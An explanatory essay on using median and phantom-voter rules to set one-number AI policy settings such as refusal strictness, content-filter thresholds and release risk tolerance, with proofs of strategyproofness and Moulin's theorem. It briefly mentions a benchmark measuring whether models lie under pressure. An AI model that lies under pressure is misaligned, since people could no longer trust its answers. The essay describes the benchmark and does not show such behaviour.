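# Median and phantom-voter rules for setting scalar AI policy parameters

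## What is a one-number AI setting, and who sets it now?

Median and phantom-voter rules combine many people's preferred values for a quantity into one number. The median rule picks the middle value. A phantom-voter rule adds some fixed ballots to the real ones, then picks the middle value of the combined set. Economists developed the theory with questions like tax rates in mind, but it also fits some decisions about artificial intelligence. Part of what an AI system does depends on quantities that somebody has to set, such as how readily a chatbot refuses requests, how much a content filter lets through, or how much danger a company tolerates in a model it is about to release.

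A *scalar parameter*, or *setting* for short, is a choice about an AI system's behaviour that can be expressed as one number on an ordered scale. The scale may be continuous, like a percentage, or have only a few steps, like the dial on an iron. The only requirement is that people agree which direction counts as "more". In the cases below, the company that makes the model picks the value or leaves it to a business customer or a user, without a vote.

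### Refusal strictness

A company that trains a language model can make it refuse more requests or fewer. Its strictness can be pictured as a setting on a scale from 0 (refuses least) to 100 (refuses most). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, controls strictness with written rules instead of a number. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how it wants its models to behave, gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. Root rules have the most authority. They are mostly prohibitions, such as those against helping with catastrophic harm, and no customer or user can switch them off. System rules come next. Only OpenAI can supply them, and it can vary them by product or by a user's age. Then come instructions from developers (business customers who build on the models), instructions from users, and finally guidelines, which context can override without an explicit instruction.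 For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

Control over strictness is therefore split. OpenAI sets a minimum for everyone. Businesses may make the model stricter than that, and OpenAI trusts that those that overdo it will lose customers to competitors. Users can adjust whatever OpenAI and the business leave open. OpenAI rewrote the document around five values on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*) but kept this division of control. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI still sets the limits, and businesses and then users steer within them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) reviews the changes and judges the new text philosophically and practically similar to the old.

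A single number from 0 to 100 simplifies all this considerably. It is most realistic when it covers one narrow class of requests. For example, people could say what percentage of borderline questions about drug doses the model should refuse.

### The blocking threshold of a content filter

A content filter is a separate check on what goes into a model and what comes out. In Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Gemini models, the filter rates the probability that a text is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. The programmer then picks one of four positions:

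| Position | What the filter stops |
| --- | --- |
| Off | nothing |
| Block few | text with a high probability of being unsafe |
| Block some | medium or high |
| Block most | low, medium or high |

The business customer makes one such choice for each of five categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content, and jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round the safety filters). Each setting has a few ordered levels, which Google's testing tool displays as sliders. In Google's own example, a studio that writes dialogue for a video game may want to allow more "dangerous" content. Players get the level the studio picked unless the studio lets them change it. Google chooses the default, which has been Off since Gemini 2.5, and always blocks certain core harms, such as content that endangers children, regardless of the customer's settings.

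The levels of the filter in this guide are based on the probability that content is unsafe, not on its severity. Google points out that "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although a reader may well find the second sentence worse. For corporate customers, Google's *Safety and content filters* describes a default method that also uses a severity score. Two people who both ask for "block some" could therefore want different things, depending on which product they have in mind. Anyone who put the level to a vote would first have to settle what the scale measures.

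### The risk a developer accepts before release

Before a company releases a model, it tests the model for dangerous abilities and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The clearest recent example of a numerical limit comes from xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), a system was fit to deploy only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted queries in an internal test on biology and chemistry. It also had to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. Both limits are cut-offs on a continuous scale, so xAI could have written 1 in 10 or 1 in 50 without changing anything else in the document. The first cut-off also shows that refusal strictness can be measured, at least for one class of requests, because the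 refusal rate is the share of queries the model doesn't answer.

Such numbers are rare. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) graded five developers on whether they stated their risk tolerance at least partly in numbers. xAI scored 75%, OpenAI 10%, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta zero. All five scored zero on a separate criterion, the process by which a company sets its tolerance. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June 2026, drops both of the company's earlier cut-offs. The company now weighs risk tiers and safety margins to reach an overall judgment.

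OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two ordered capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks, and for a model at Critical it requires such safeguards during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to use. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time, because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. These levels grade ability, but the amount of risk OpenAI will accept depends on the word "sufficiently", which has no number attached. People inside the company decide what it means in each case. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the outcome,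 and the company has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework.

Regulators play a smaller part in this than one might expect. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* exists to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Both call for the developer to write a document on how it assesses and reduces severe risks. The California act's definition of catastrophic risk, which xAI reproduces, starts at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Those figures determine which harms count, but xAI and OpenAI each set their own number for how probable such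 a harm may be before they must hold a model back.

### When one value has to serve everybody

Many settings need no vote because they affect only the person who chooses them, and the system can hold a different value for each person. OpenAI took this approach to style in October 2026, when it removed most of its detailed style rules. Its reasoning, as Infobae relays it, was that the form of an answer should follow each user's preferences, language and culture. Asking the public for the best answer length and giving everyone the median would leave nearly everyone worse off than letting each person set the length with a slider.

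A personal slider doesn't work when one user's choice can harm other people. A person who wants help with a pathogen would set refusal strictness to zero, and the people endangered would have no say in that choice. OpenAI gives a related reason for its root rules, which it says it imposes only where it believes the whole range of businesses and users needs them. Release decisions are also hard to individualise. A company can restrict access to a model, but it cannot shield people without access from the consequences of releasing it to others. Even a setting that everyone is free to change needs a default, which stays in effect for people who never change it.

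Training creates a less visible case. Many developers pay people to compare pairs of answers, fit one scoring function to all the comparisons, and then train the model to produce answers that score well. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when these people hold different values, the single score aggregates their preferences, even if nobody intended it to. In an idealised version of the procedure, it ranks answers exactly as the Borda count would. The Borda count is an eighteenth-century voting rule that ranks each option by how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative.

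OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that if models judged instructions by the company's own view of the social good, OpenAI would end up "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a principled reason to leave as much as possible to users, and it has force for everything below the root level. It does not help with setting the minimum itself or the defaults, where someone has to choose one value for everyone. A vote is one way to choose it, although who has the right to decide how the votes count is also disputed.

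### Peaks, honest ballots and an impossibility theorem

In 1948, the economist Duncan Black studied how a group votes on one shared value. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives the examples of a parliament choosing a tax rate and housemates choosing a thermostat setting. A person's *peak* is the value they like best. Their preferences are *single-peaked* if, on each side of the peak, they always prefer the value closer to it. Someone whose peak is 30 then prefers 40 to 60, and 20 to 5. The definition doesn't determine whether they prefer 20 to 45, because those values are on opposite sides of the peak. It uses only the order of the values, so it applies to Google's four filter positions as well as to percentages.

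The theory of median rules assumes that people's preferences are single-peaked. Someone who would accept either extreme but despises the compromise does not satisfy this assumption, and such preferences are one source of misreporting.

A voting rule is *anonymous* if it counts ballots without regard to who cast them. It is *strategyproof* if no one can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. Most familiar rules are not strategyproof. For example, suppose five people choose between a loose, a moderate and a strict refusal policy. The policy with the most votes wins, and ties go to the looser one. Two people favour loose, two favour moderate and one favours strict. If everyone votes honestly, loose wins, which is the worst outcome for the person who favours strict. If that person votes for moderate instead, moderate wins by three to two, which they prefer.

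Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that no redesign removes this problem in general. If there are at least three possible results, each of them can win, and voters may rank them in any order, then the only strategyproof rule is dictatorship, under which one particular person's favourite always wins. Dictatorship is not anonymous, so under those conditions any rule that treats all voters alike sometimes rewards a false ballot.

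Single-peaked preferences avoid this problem because they break the condition that voters may rank the results in any order. Suppose one voter ranks the policies loose, moderate, strict; a second ranks them moderate, strict, loose; and a third ranks them strict, loose, moderate. Two of the three prefer loose to moderate, two prefer moderate to strict, and two prefer strict to loose, so whichever policy wins, a majority prefers another. Every such cycle over three values requires at least one voter to rank the middle value last, as the third voter does here, and single-peaked preferences rule that out.

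When preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, some value beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, and Elkind and colleagues prove that a rule that always picks this value is strategyproof. Single-peaked preferences make strategyproof rules possible, but the group still has to choose one, because lying can still help under other rules. The five voters who chose between loose, moderate and strict could all have had single-peaked preferences, and the lie would still have worked.

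Suppose five voters have peaks of 10, 20, 30, 70 and 90 on the refusal scale from 0 to 100. If they all report honestly, the average of their answers is 44 and the median is 30. Nobody's favourite is 44. The voters at 10, 20 and 30 prefer 30 to 44 because 44 is further above their peaks, while the voters at 70 and 90 prefer 44 because 30 is further below theirs.

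## Why does a median vote remove the reward for exaggeration?

The average of 44 holds only if all five voters report honestly, and every one of them can do better by lying. If the others stay honest, the voter with a peak of 70, who finds 44 too lax, can raise the average to 50 by reporting 100. Likewise, the voter with a peak of 30, who finds 44 too strict, can lower it to 38 by reporting 0. These lies take little skill, because a voter usually only has to guess whether the result will be above or below their peak.

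### Where exaggeration leads under averaging

When a rule averages five reports on a scale from 0 to 100, each voter can shift the result by at most 20 points. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, work out the best report for a voter who knows what the others will report. The sum of the other four reports, divided by five, is the result if this voter reports 0. If that result is above the voter's peak, the value they most want, their best report is 0. If it is more than 20 points below the peak, their best report is 100, although the result will still fall short. Otherwise, some report puts the result exactly on the peak.

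Suppose the five voters start out honest and then switch one at a time to their best ballot. The voter at 70 goes first and reports 100, which raises the average from 44 to 50. The voter at 90 also reports 100, which raises it to 52. Then the voters at 30, 20 and 10 each drop to 0, and the average falls to 46, 42 and finally 40. It stops there because the three low voters would like a lower result but can't report less than 0, and the other two would like a higher one but can't report more than 100. These final ballots are a *Nash equilibrium*, which means that no voter can gain by changing only their own ballot.

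All five voters have now lied, but the result is only 4 points below the honest average because the lies mostly cancelled out. The three voters who wanted less strictness lowered their ballots by a total of 60 points (10 + 20 + 30), while the two who wanted more raised theirs by 40 (30 + 10). The net drop of 20 points, divided among five ballots, lowers the average by 4.

Some equilibrium ballots are not extreme. If the middle voter's peak were 45 instead of 30, that voter would report 25, because the average of 0, 0, 25, 100 and 100 is 45.

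There is never more than one equilibrium result. Suppose there were two, with results of 40 and 50. Anyone who reports more than 0 in the second equilibrium must have a peak of at least 50, since voters with lower peaks would report 0 to pull the result down. These voters all report 100 in the first equilibrium, because a result of 40 is below their peaks. Nobody therefore reports less in the first equilibrium than in the second, so the first average must be at least as high as the second, which is impossible because 40 is less than 50.

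Renault and Trannoy prove that this single result is always a median. With five voters, the median is taken over their real peaks and four fixed ballots at 20, 40, 60 and 80. The combined list is 10, 20, 20, 30, 40, 60, 70, 80, 90, and its middle value is 40. In general, the number of fixed ballots is one less than the number of voters, and they are evenly spaced along the scale. A rule that takes the median of real and fixed ballots is called a *generalized median*, and the version with even spacing is the *linear median*. Each fixed ballot is placed at the average that results when some voters report 100 and the rest report 0. If two of five voters report 100, the average is 40, and if three do, it is 60.

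If people vote strategically, a developer that averages their answers gets the linear median of their peaks, not the average of their opinions. It could have computed that median directly from honest ballots. Yamamura (2008), in *An "Invisible Hand" in Votes*, shows that the same problem affects any anonymous rule that uses only the reported peaks, can produce any value on the scale, and responds to every change in a report by moving continuously in the same direction. The equilibrium result is always a generalized median. Its fixed ballots are the results the original rule would give if one voter reported the top of the scale and the rest the bottom, if two voters reported the top, and so on. Yamamura considers this good because generalized medians are reasonable rules, but bad because a group that wants the average cannot get it this way.

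Voters can reach the equilibrium without calculating it. In *Generalized average rules as stable Nash mechanisms to implement generalized median rules*, Yamamura and Kawasaki (2013) show that any sequence of best replies converges to an equilibrium, wherever it starts, under averaging and a wider class of rules based on the average.

A French training tax provides some evidence of this behaviour outside theory. Firms must pay the tax but choose which schools or programmes receive it. With two possible recipients, the final split is the average of the firms' choices, weighted by how much each firm pays. *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) reports that firms, especially small ones, typically give everything to one institution, although they may divide the money. That fits the prediction of extreme ballots, but a small firm may also just prefer the school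 it recruits from. Laboratory subjects exaggerate less than the theory predicts.

### Why lying doesn't help under the median

The table compares the average and the median when one of the five voters misreports and the other four stay honest.

| Voter's peak | Voter's report | Average (honest: 44) | Median (honest: 30) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| 70 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| 30 | 0 | 38 | 20 |
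| 10 | 0 | 42 | 30 |
| 10 | 50 | 52 | 50 |
| 10 | 80 | 58 | 70 |

None of these lies brings the median closer to the liar's peak. To prove that no lie can, suppose the number of ballots is odd and all but one are fixed, and let *m* be the median when the remaining voter is honest.

- If the voter's peak is below *m*, their honest ballot is below *m* too. Any other report up to *m* leaves the result where it is. A report above *m* moves one ballot from the lower side to the upper side, so the median either stays put or rises, away from the voter's peak.
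- If the voter's peak is above *m*, any other report from *m* upwards changes nothing, and a report below *m* can only leave the result alone or lower it. Again, it can only move away from the peak.
- If the voter's peak is exactly *m*, the voter already has their favourite value.

A misreport can only leave the median unchanged or move it away from the voter's peak, so a voter with single-peaked preferences never gains from one. This holds whatever the other ballots are, so the voter doesn't need to know whether the others are honest, confused or lying. Under averaging, however, a voter's best report depends on the sum of everyone else's reports.

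Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, define a strategyproof rule by this property: a misreport either leaves the result unchanged or moves it further from the voter's peak on the same side. They also explain why a weaker condition would not be enough. Suppose a voter with a peak of 10 faces a result of 30, and some lie would bring it down to 2. The voter could well prefer 2 to 30, and would then tell the lie.

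The median rule has a weakness that averaging lacks. If all five voters report 80, the result is 80, and none of them can change it alone because the other four ballots remain at 80. This is also a Nash equilibrium, although 80 is far above three of the five peaks. Nunez and Xefteris point out in *Implementation via approval mechanisms* that the median rule has an equilibrium like this for every value. Yamamura suggests that a rule like averaging could be a good alternative if such outcomes are a serious problem, because its equilibrium result is unique.

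A public vote seems unlikely to end up there. Each voter would have to replace an honest ballot, which could never leave them worse off, with a number that gains them nothing. The equilibrium is also fragile, because the result would drop to 30 if the voters at 10, 20 and 30 all went back to honest ballots. Yamamura proves that the honest median is the only result that can survive when groups can change their ballots together.

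### Majorities and organised groups

Black studied committees that compare proposals two at a time. *Duncan Black*, Vlek's (2009) lecture slides on Black's 1948 paper, presents his proof that the median peak wins every such comparison when the number of voters is odd. In the example, 30 beats any lower value because the voters at 30, 70 and 90 prefer it, and it beats any higher value because the voters at 10, 20 and 30 do. The same argument works for any odd number of voters, since more than half have peaks at or above the median and more than half at or below it. A developer that sets strictness at the median can therefore tell critics that no other value would have won a majority against it. It could not say that of the average, 44, which loses to 30 by three votes to two.

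Groups can't gain by coordinating their ballots either. Suppose some of the five voters want to push the result above 30. Only the voters at 70 and 90 would join, because a higher result would be worse for everyone with a peak of 30 or less. The other three ballots are all at 30 or below, so the median can't rise no matter what those two report. The same reasoning applies to voters who want a lower result. If a group includes people from both sides, any change in the result makes some of its members worse off.

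This guarantee covers coordinated lying but not bribery. If the voters at 70 and 90 paid the voter at 30 to report 70, the median would rise to 70.

Averaging does not protect honest voters in this way. If the voters at 70 and 90 both report 100 while the rest stay honest, the average rises from 44 to 52 and both gain. Renault and Trannoy note that once the averaging rule reaches equilibrium, with everyone exaggerating as much as they want to, no group can do better by changing its members' ballots together.

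Black's result also requires that the choices differ in only one dimension, as Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) point out in *Aggregation and Social Choice*. If a developer held a single vote on refusal strictness and accepted risk together, there might be no combination that could beat all the others.

### Even numbers of voters and the tie-breaking ballot

With an even number of voters, there can be two middle values. If a sixth person with a peak of 50 joins, the peaks are 10, 20, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the middle values are 30 and 50. A vote between any two values from 30 to 50 ties three to three, so majority voting alone cannot choose among them.

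The usual textbook solution is to take the midpoint of the two middle values, here 40, but this brings back the reward for exaggeration. If the voter who wants 50 reports 70 instead, the middle values become 30 and 70, and the midpoint moves from 40 to 50.

A better solution is to add a seventh ballot that nobody casts, with its value fixed before the vote. A fixed ballot at 0 makes the result the lower of the two middle values, 30, and one at 100 makes it the upper, 50. A fixed ballot at 40 gives 40, the same result as the midpoint rule, but the voter at 50 can no longer raise it by exaggerating. If that voter reports 70, the ballots are 10, 20, 30, 40, 70, 70 and 90, and the result is still 40. The three-case proof applies unchanged because it doesn't depend on where the other ballots come from.

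In Black's version, the committee's chair breaks the tie. If the chair is one of the voters, this is equivalent to counting the chair's ballot twice. Voters still gain nothing by lying, but the rule is no longer anonymous.

The tie-breaking ballot is already a phantom. In a large electorate it often makes little difference, because the two middle peaks tend to be close together, but it matters a great deal if opinion is evenly split. With half a million people at 10 and half a million at 90, a phantom at 0 gives a refusal strictness of 10, a phantom at 50 gives 50, and a phantom at 100 gives 90. The voters set only the limits, and the phantom determines where the result falls between them. The designer can also use more than one phantom. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, showed that adding more of them yields a family of strategyproof rules.

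### Does exaggeration matter among a million voters?

One defence of averaging is that a voter in a large electorate gains almost nothing by exaggerating. In a vote of a million people, someone with a peak of 70 who reports 100 raises the average by 0.00003 points. It seems odd to give up a simple and familiar rule to prevent that. As Renault and Trannoy summarise it, Ehlers, Peters and Storcken proved in 2004 that averaging is the only anonymous rule that respects unanimous votes and meets a weakened version of strategyproofness for large electorates. Their theorem concerns choices in several dimensions, so it does not directly settle the case of one setting, but it reflects the same intuition that such a small gain gives voters little reason to exaggerate.

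This argument is convincing for an isolated voter but much less so for the electorate as a whole. Typing 100 takes no more effort than typing 70, so even a tiny gain may tempt people to exaggerate. If many do, their combined effect does not shrink as the electorate grows.

In a large electorate, the equilibrium result under averaging is the value that matches the percentage of voters with peaks above it. (In the five-voter example, the result is 40, and 40% of the voters have peaks above 40.) Renault and Trannoy use this to show that strategic voting can move the result up to about 21 points from the honest average in either direction. In the worst case, 71% of people have a peak of 71 and everyone else has a peak of 0, so the honest average is about 50. If the first group all report 100 and the others report 0, the average is 71, which is what the first group wanted. Renault and Trannoy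 found in related work that a large electorate converges to the same result even when voters don't know each other's peaks.

With strategic voters, averaging can even land further from the honest average than the median does. In another of their examples, 60% of people have peaks spread evenly between 0 and 40, and the other 40% have a peak of exactly 40. The honest average is 28 and the median is about 33, but averaging gives 40 when people vote strategically.

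Renault and Trannoy nevertheless see an advantage in averaging when opinion is polarised. If the average of people's true preferences is 50, strategic voting under averaging cannot push the result below about 29 or above about 71, whereas the median could be anywhere on the scale. With 51% of people at 0 and 49% at 100, the median is 0 and averaging gives 49. Anyone who finds 49 fairer has a good reason to reject the plain median, but the linear median is a better alternative than averaging because it gives practically the same result without rewarding anybody for lying.

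Organised groups are the more practical worry. Under averaging, a bloc's effect on the result is its share of the electorate multiplied by how far its members exaggerate. If 50,000 of the million voters have a peak of 70 and a campaign persuades them all to report 100, the average rises by 5% of their 30-point exaggeration, or 1.5 points. A bloc of 100,000 would raise it by 3 points. The campaign can ask for this openly, since its supporters get a result they like better. The same arithmetic applies if a developer averages preference scores that a system has learned from different people. Under a median vote with an honest result of 30, the campaign would not change the result, because its supporters' ballots were already above 30.

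The people who lose most from such campaigns may be those who refuse to exaggerate. If the voter at 30 in the five-voter example reports honestly while everyone else goes to an extreme, the average settles at 46. It would have been 40 if that voter had exaggerated too, so honesty leaves the result 6 points further from the value they wanted.

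## What are phantom voters, and which truthful rules do they cover?

*Phantom voters*, or *phantoms*, are fixed ballots that a designer adds to the real ones. Moulin showed in 1980 that if a rule uses only voters' peaks, treats all voters alike and never rewards lying, it must be a median of real ballots and phantoms.

### Moulin's theorem

A rule is *peaks-only* if its result depends on people's peaks and on nothing else in their preferences. Suppose *n* voters have single-peaked preferences and the rule is peaks-only. Then the rule is anonymous and strategyproof if and only if there are *n* + 1 fixed values on the scale, *a*₀ ≤ *a*₁ ≤ … ≤ *a*ₙ, such that

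result = median(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ, *a*₀, …, *a*ₙ),

where *r*₁ to *r*ₙ are the voters' ballots. The list contains 2*n* + 1 numbers. That is always odd, so there is always a single middle value, even if the number of voters is even.

Five voters need six phantoms, and the result is the sixth of eleven numbers. For the voters at 10, 20, 30, 70 and 90, four choices of phantoms give four different results:

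| Rule | Phantoms | All eleven numbers in order | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain median | 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0, 10, 20, **30**, 70, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 30 |
| Linear median | 0, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 0, 10, 20, 20, 30, **40**, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 40 |
| Median with a floor of 35 | 35, 35, 35, 100, 100, 100 | 10, 20, 30, 35, 35, **35**, 70, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 35 |
| Always 50 | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 10, 20, 30, 50, 50, **50**, 50, 50, 50, 70, 90 | 50 |

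All four rules are strategyproof, although the last is so only because it ignores the voters.

If all five voters wanted 10, the rule with a floor would still give 35. A rule is *efficient* if it never picks a value when some other value would be better for at least one voter and worse for none. With single-peaked preferences, this means the result always lies between the lowest and highest peaks. An efficient rule must therefore give 0 when everyone votes 0. In that case the middle number is the lowest phantom, so the lowest phantom must be at 0. By the same reasoning, the highest must be at 100. Both can be dropped, because removing one number from each end of a list leaves its middle unchanged. An efficient rule therefore needs only *n* − 1 phantoms, which is why the linear median for five voters needed only the four at 20, 40, 60 and 80.

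Efficiency depends only on the voters' preferences, so a developer with legal or safety reasons for a floor might deliberately give up efficiency. Jennings and colleagues show that a strategyproof rule is efficient if every value on the scale can win under some set of ballots, so a developer that doesn't want to rule out any value gets efficiency without imposing a further condition.

Moulin called the median the "Condorcet procedure" and concluded that objecting to it or to one of its variants makes little sense. That conclusion is stronger than his theorem supports, because some of the variants are nothing like a median. With all four movable phantoms at 0, the outcome for the five voters is the lowest ballot, 10. With all four at 100, it is the highest ballot, 90, and with all four at 62, it is 62. A designer who knew the ballots could obtain any value from 10 to 90 with an efficient,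 anonymous and strategyproof rule.

### Why there are no other rules

The proof that nobody gains by lying under a median also holds when phantoms are added, and this establishes half of the theorem. The harder half is to show that no other anonymous, peaks-only rule is strategyproof. The proof by Jennings and colleagues relies on the fact that, under a strategyproof rule, moving a ballot from below the result to the bottom of the scale doesn't change the result.

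Suppose a voter reports 20, the result is 40, and the voter then switches to 0.

- The result can't fall. If it did, some voter with a true peak of 20 would prefer the new value and could get it by reporting 0.
- The result can't rise. If it did, a voter with a true peak of 0 would do better by reporting 20, which would bring the result back down to 40.

The result therefore stays at 40. By symmetry, any ballot above the result can move to 100 without changing the result.

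Under the linear median, the five voters get 40, which is nobody's ballot. Moving the ballots at 10, 20 and 30 to 0 and those at 70 and 90 to 100, one at a time, leaves the result at 40. So the rule must give the original ballots the same result as when two voters report 100 and three report 0. Because the rule is anonymous, it doesn't matter which two voters report 100.

Let *a*ₖ be the result when *k* voters report 100 and everyone else reports 0. The *n* + 1 values from *a*₀ to *a*ₙ are the phantoms. They are in ascending order because, under a strategyproof rule, raising a ballot never lowers the result.

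We still need to check that the result is the median. Suppose the result is *a*ₖ and nobody voted for exactly that value. Then *k* ballots are above it and *n* − *k* are below. The *k* phantoms from *a*₀ to *a*ₖ₋₁ are at or below it, and the other *n* − *k* are at or above it. This leaves *n* numbers on each side of *a*ₖ, so it is the median.

Sometimes the result is one of the ballots, such as 30 under the plain median. Moving that ballot to 0 can't raise the result, and moving it to 100 can't lower it. So 30 lies between *a*₂ (the result if only the two higher voters report 100) and *a*₃ (the result if the voter at 30 joins them). Three ballots and *a*₀, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are then at or below 30, which makes six of the eleven numbers. Six are also at or above it, so 30 is again the median.

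This proof also provides a test for any anonymous rule that uses only peaks. The phantoms are the rule's results when each voter's peak is at one end of the scale or the other. If the median of the peaks and these phantoms differs from the rule's result on even one set of ballots, the rule is not truthful. Averaging fails this test because its results at the extremes are the phantoms of the linear median, which gives 40 for the five voters, while averaging gives 44.

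The proof also shows that every rule in the family protects against organised groups in the same way as the plain median. If everyone in a group wants a higher result, their honest ballots already have the same effect as ballots at 100, so no joint lie can raise it further. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026), in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, note that every strategyproof rule has this protection when preferences are single-peaked. They also show that if voters may instead rank three or more options in any order, then under every peaks-only rule except dictatorship, some group has a lie whose benefits it can recognise without knowing how anyone else will vote.

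### Grading curves

With a million voters, a rule would need a million and one phantoms, which is an awkward list to publish. Jennings and colleagues describe the same rules with a *grading curve*, a function *g* that gives, for each value *y* of the setting, the share of voters who must vote for *y* or higher for the result to be at least *y*. The result is the highest *y* for which the share of ballots at or above *y* is at least *g*(*y*).

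The plain median's curve is flat at 50%. The linear median's curve is a straight line, so a strictness of at least 40 needs the support of 40% of voters, and a strictness of at least 70 needs 70%.

| Value *y* | Share of the five ballots at or above *y* | Share needed, plain median | Share needed, linear median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 30 | 60% | **50%** | 30% |
| 40 | 40% | 50% | **40%** |
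| 50 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 70 | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| 90 | 20% | 50% | 90% |

The plain median stops at 30, because only 40% of the ballots are at or above any value just over 30. The linear median stops at 40, because 41 would need 41% of the ballots to be at or above it. Both results match those found with phantoms.

The two forms always agree. The median of eleven numbers is at least *y* when six or more of them are. If two of the six phantoms are below *y*, the other four are at or above it, so at least two voters must be too. In general, the number of voters who must be at or above *y* equals the number of phantoms below *y*. For the linear median and a strictness of 35, the phantoms below are 0 and 20, so two voters are enough. The straight line gives 35% of five voters, or 1.75, which rounds up to two.

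The curve rises at each phantom and is flat elsewhere, so it is easy to translate between the two. With a floor of 35, no phantom is below 35, so the result is at least 35 even without any voter's support. With a ceiling of 60, all six phantoms are at or below 60, so a result of 61 would need the support of six voters, and there are only five.

A grading curve also turns the choice of one number into a series of yes-or-no votes, each with its own threshold. Salvador Barberà, Faruk Gul and Ennio Stacchetti developed this view of strategyproof rules in the early 1990s. It suits a scale with only a few steps, such as Google's four filter positions. Suppose a company requires 25% support to reach "block few", 50% to reach "block some" and 75% to reach "block most". Of 100 voters, 20 want Off, 25 want "block few", 35 want "block some" and 20 want "block most". Then 80% want at least "block few",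 55% want at least "block some" and 20% want "block most". Only the first two meet their thresholds, so the filter is set to "block some". A higher position can't pass when a lower one fails, because support never increases from one position to the next, while the threshold rises.

This seems to be the clearest way to explain the rule for a public vote, because people are used to some decisions needing a larger majority than others. Phantom voters are harder to justify to people who lost because of them.

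### One curve for electorates of every size

Moulin's theorem applies to a fixed number of voters. It doesn't specify how the phantoms for five voters relate to those for ten, so a rule could be strategyproof for every number of voters and still give strange results when that number changes.

For example, suppose the rule is that strictness rises to the highest value that at least three voters support. With five voters, this is the plain median, so the ballots 10, 20, 30, 70 and 90 give 30. If the company holds the vote in two countries and five voters in each cast these same ballots, each country gets 30. But if the company pools all ten ballots, the rule gives 70, the third-highest ballot.

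A rule is *consistent* if, whenever two separate groups of voters get the same result, the merged group gets that result too. Jennings and colleagues prove that a strategyproof, anonymous rule is consistent if and only if the same grading curve applies to electorates of every size. The rule in the example is not consistent because it requires three voters, which is 60% of five but only 30% of ten.

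An example shows why a single curve is enough. Suppose two groups both get 30. In each group, every value below 30 has enough support and every value above 30 has too little. A value's support in the merged group is the average of its support in the two groups, weighted by their size. If its support meets the same threshold in both groups, so does the average, and if it falls short in both, the average does too. The merged result is therefore 30.

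For the other direction, if a rule is consistent, merging an electorate with exact copies of itself must leave the result unchanged, however many copies are added. So the result depends only on the share of voters who cast each ballot, not on the number of voters. For example, the result when two of five voters report 100 and the rest report 0 must equal the result when four of ten report 100 and the rest report 0. The first result is a phantom for five voters and the second is a phantom for ten, so the two sets of phantoms fit on the same curve.

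A single curve has another advantage when voting is optional. If the curve allows every value to win, nobody can get a better result by abstaining than by voting honestly. Suppose the result without a certain voter is 40 and that voter's peak is 20. Their ballot reduces the share of support for every value above 20, so the result can't rise above 40. The ballot also adds to the support for every value up to 20, so the result can't fall below 20.

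The shape of the curve determines how far a few extra ballots can move the result in a large electorate. If half of a huge electorate votes 10 and the other half votes 90, the plain median with a threshold of exactly 50% gives 90. One extra ballot at 0 pushes support for 90 just below half, and the result drops to 10. The linear median gives 50, and one extra ballot barely moves it. For curves that allow every value to win, Jennings and colleagues' results imply that such jumps are impossible exactly when the curve has no flat stretch.

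### Rules that give some voters more power

Some AI decisions might call for a rule that is not anonymous. For example, a government might let a developer's customers vote on refusal strictness but give a regulator a special role. Moulin also described the strategyproof, peaks-only rules for this case, which need a fixed value for every possible group of voters instead of one for every number of voters.

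For each group *S*, let *b*(*S*) be the result when everyone in *S* reports 100 and everyone else reports 0. Adding members to a group can never lower this value. If all members of *S* report at least *b*(*S*), they can guarantee a result at least that high, whatever the others do. If one of them reports less, the group guarantees only that lowest ballot. The result is the highest value that any group guarantees:

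result = max over all groups *S* of min(*b*(*S*), lowest ballot in *S*).

This is the *max-min form*. The empty group counts too, and it guarantees the floor, if there is one.

Suppose strictness is currently 50, and one of the five voters is a regulator who can veto any loosening. The other four can't bring strictness below 50 unless the regulator agrees. Otherwise, the majority decides. Three lines define this rule:

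- Any group of three or more voters has a fixed value of 100.
- A group of one or two that includes the regulator has a fixed value of 50.
- Any other group has a fixed value of 0.

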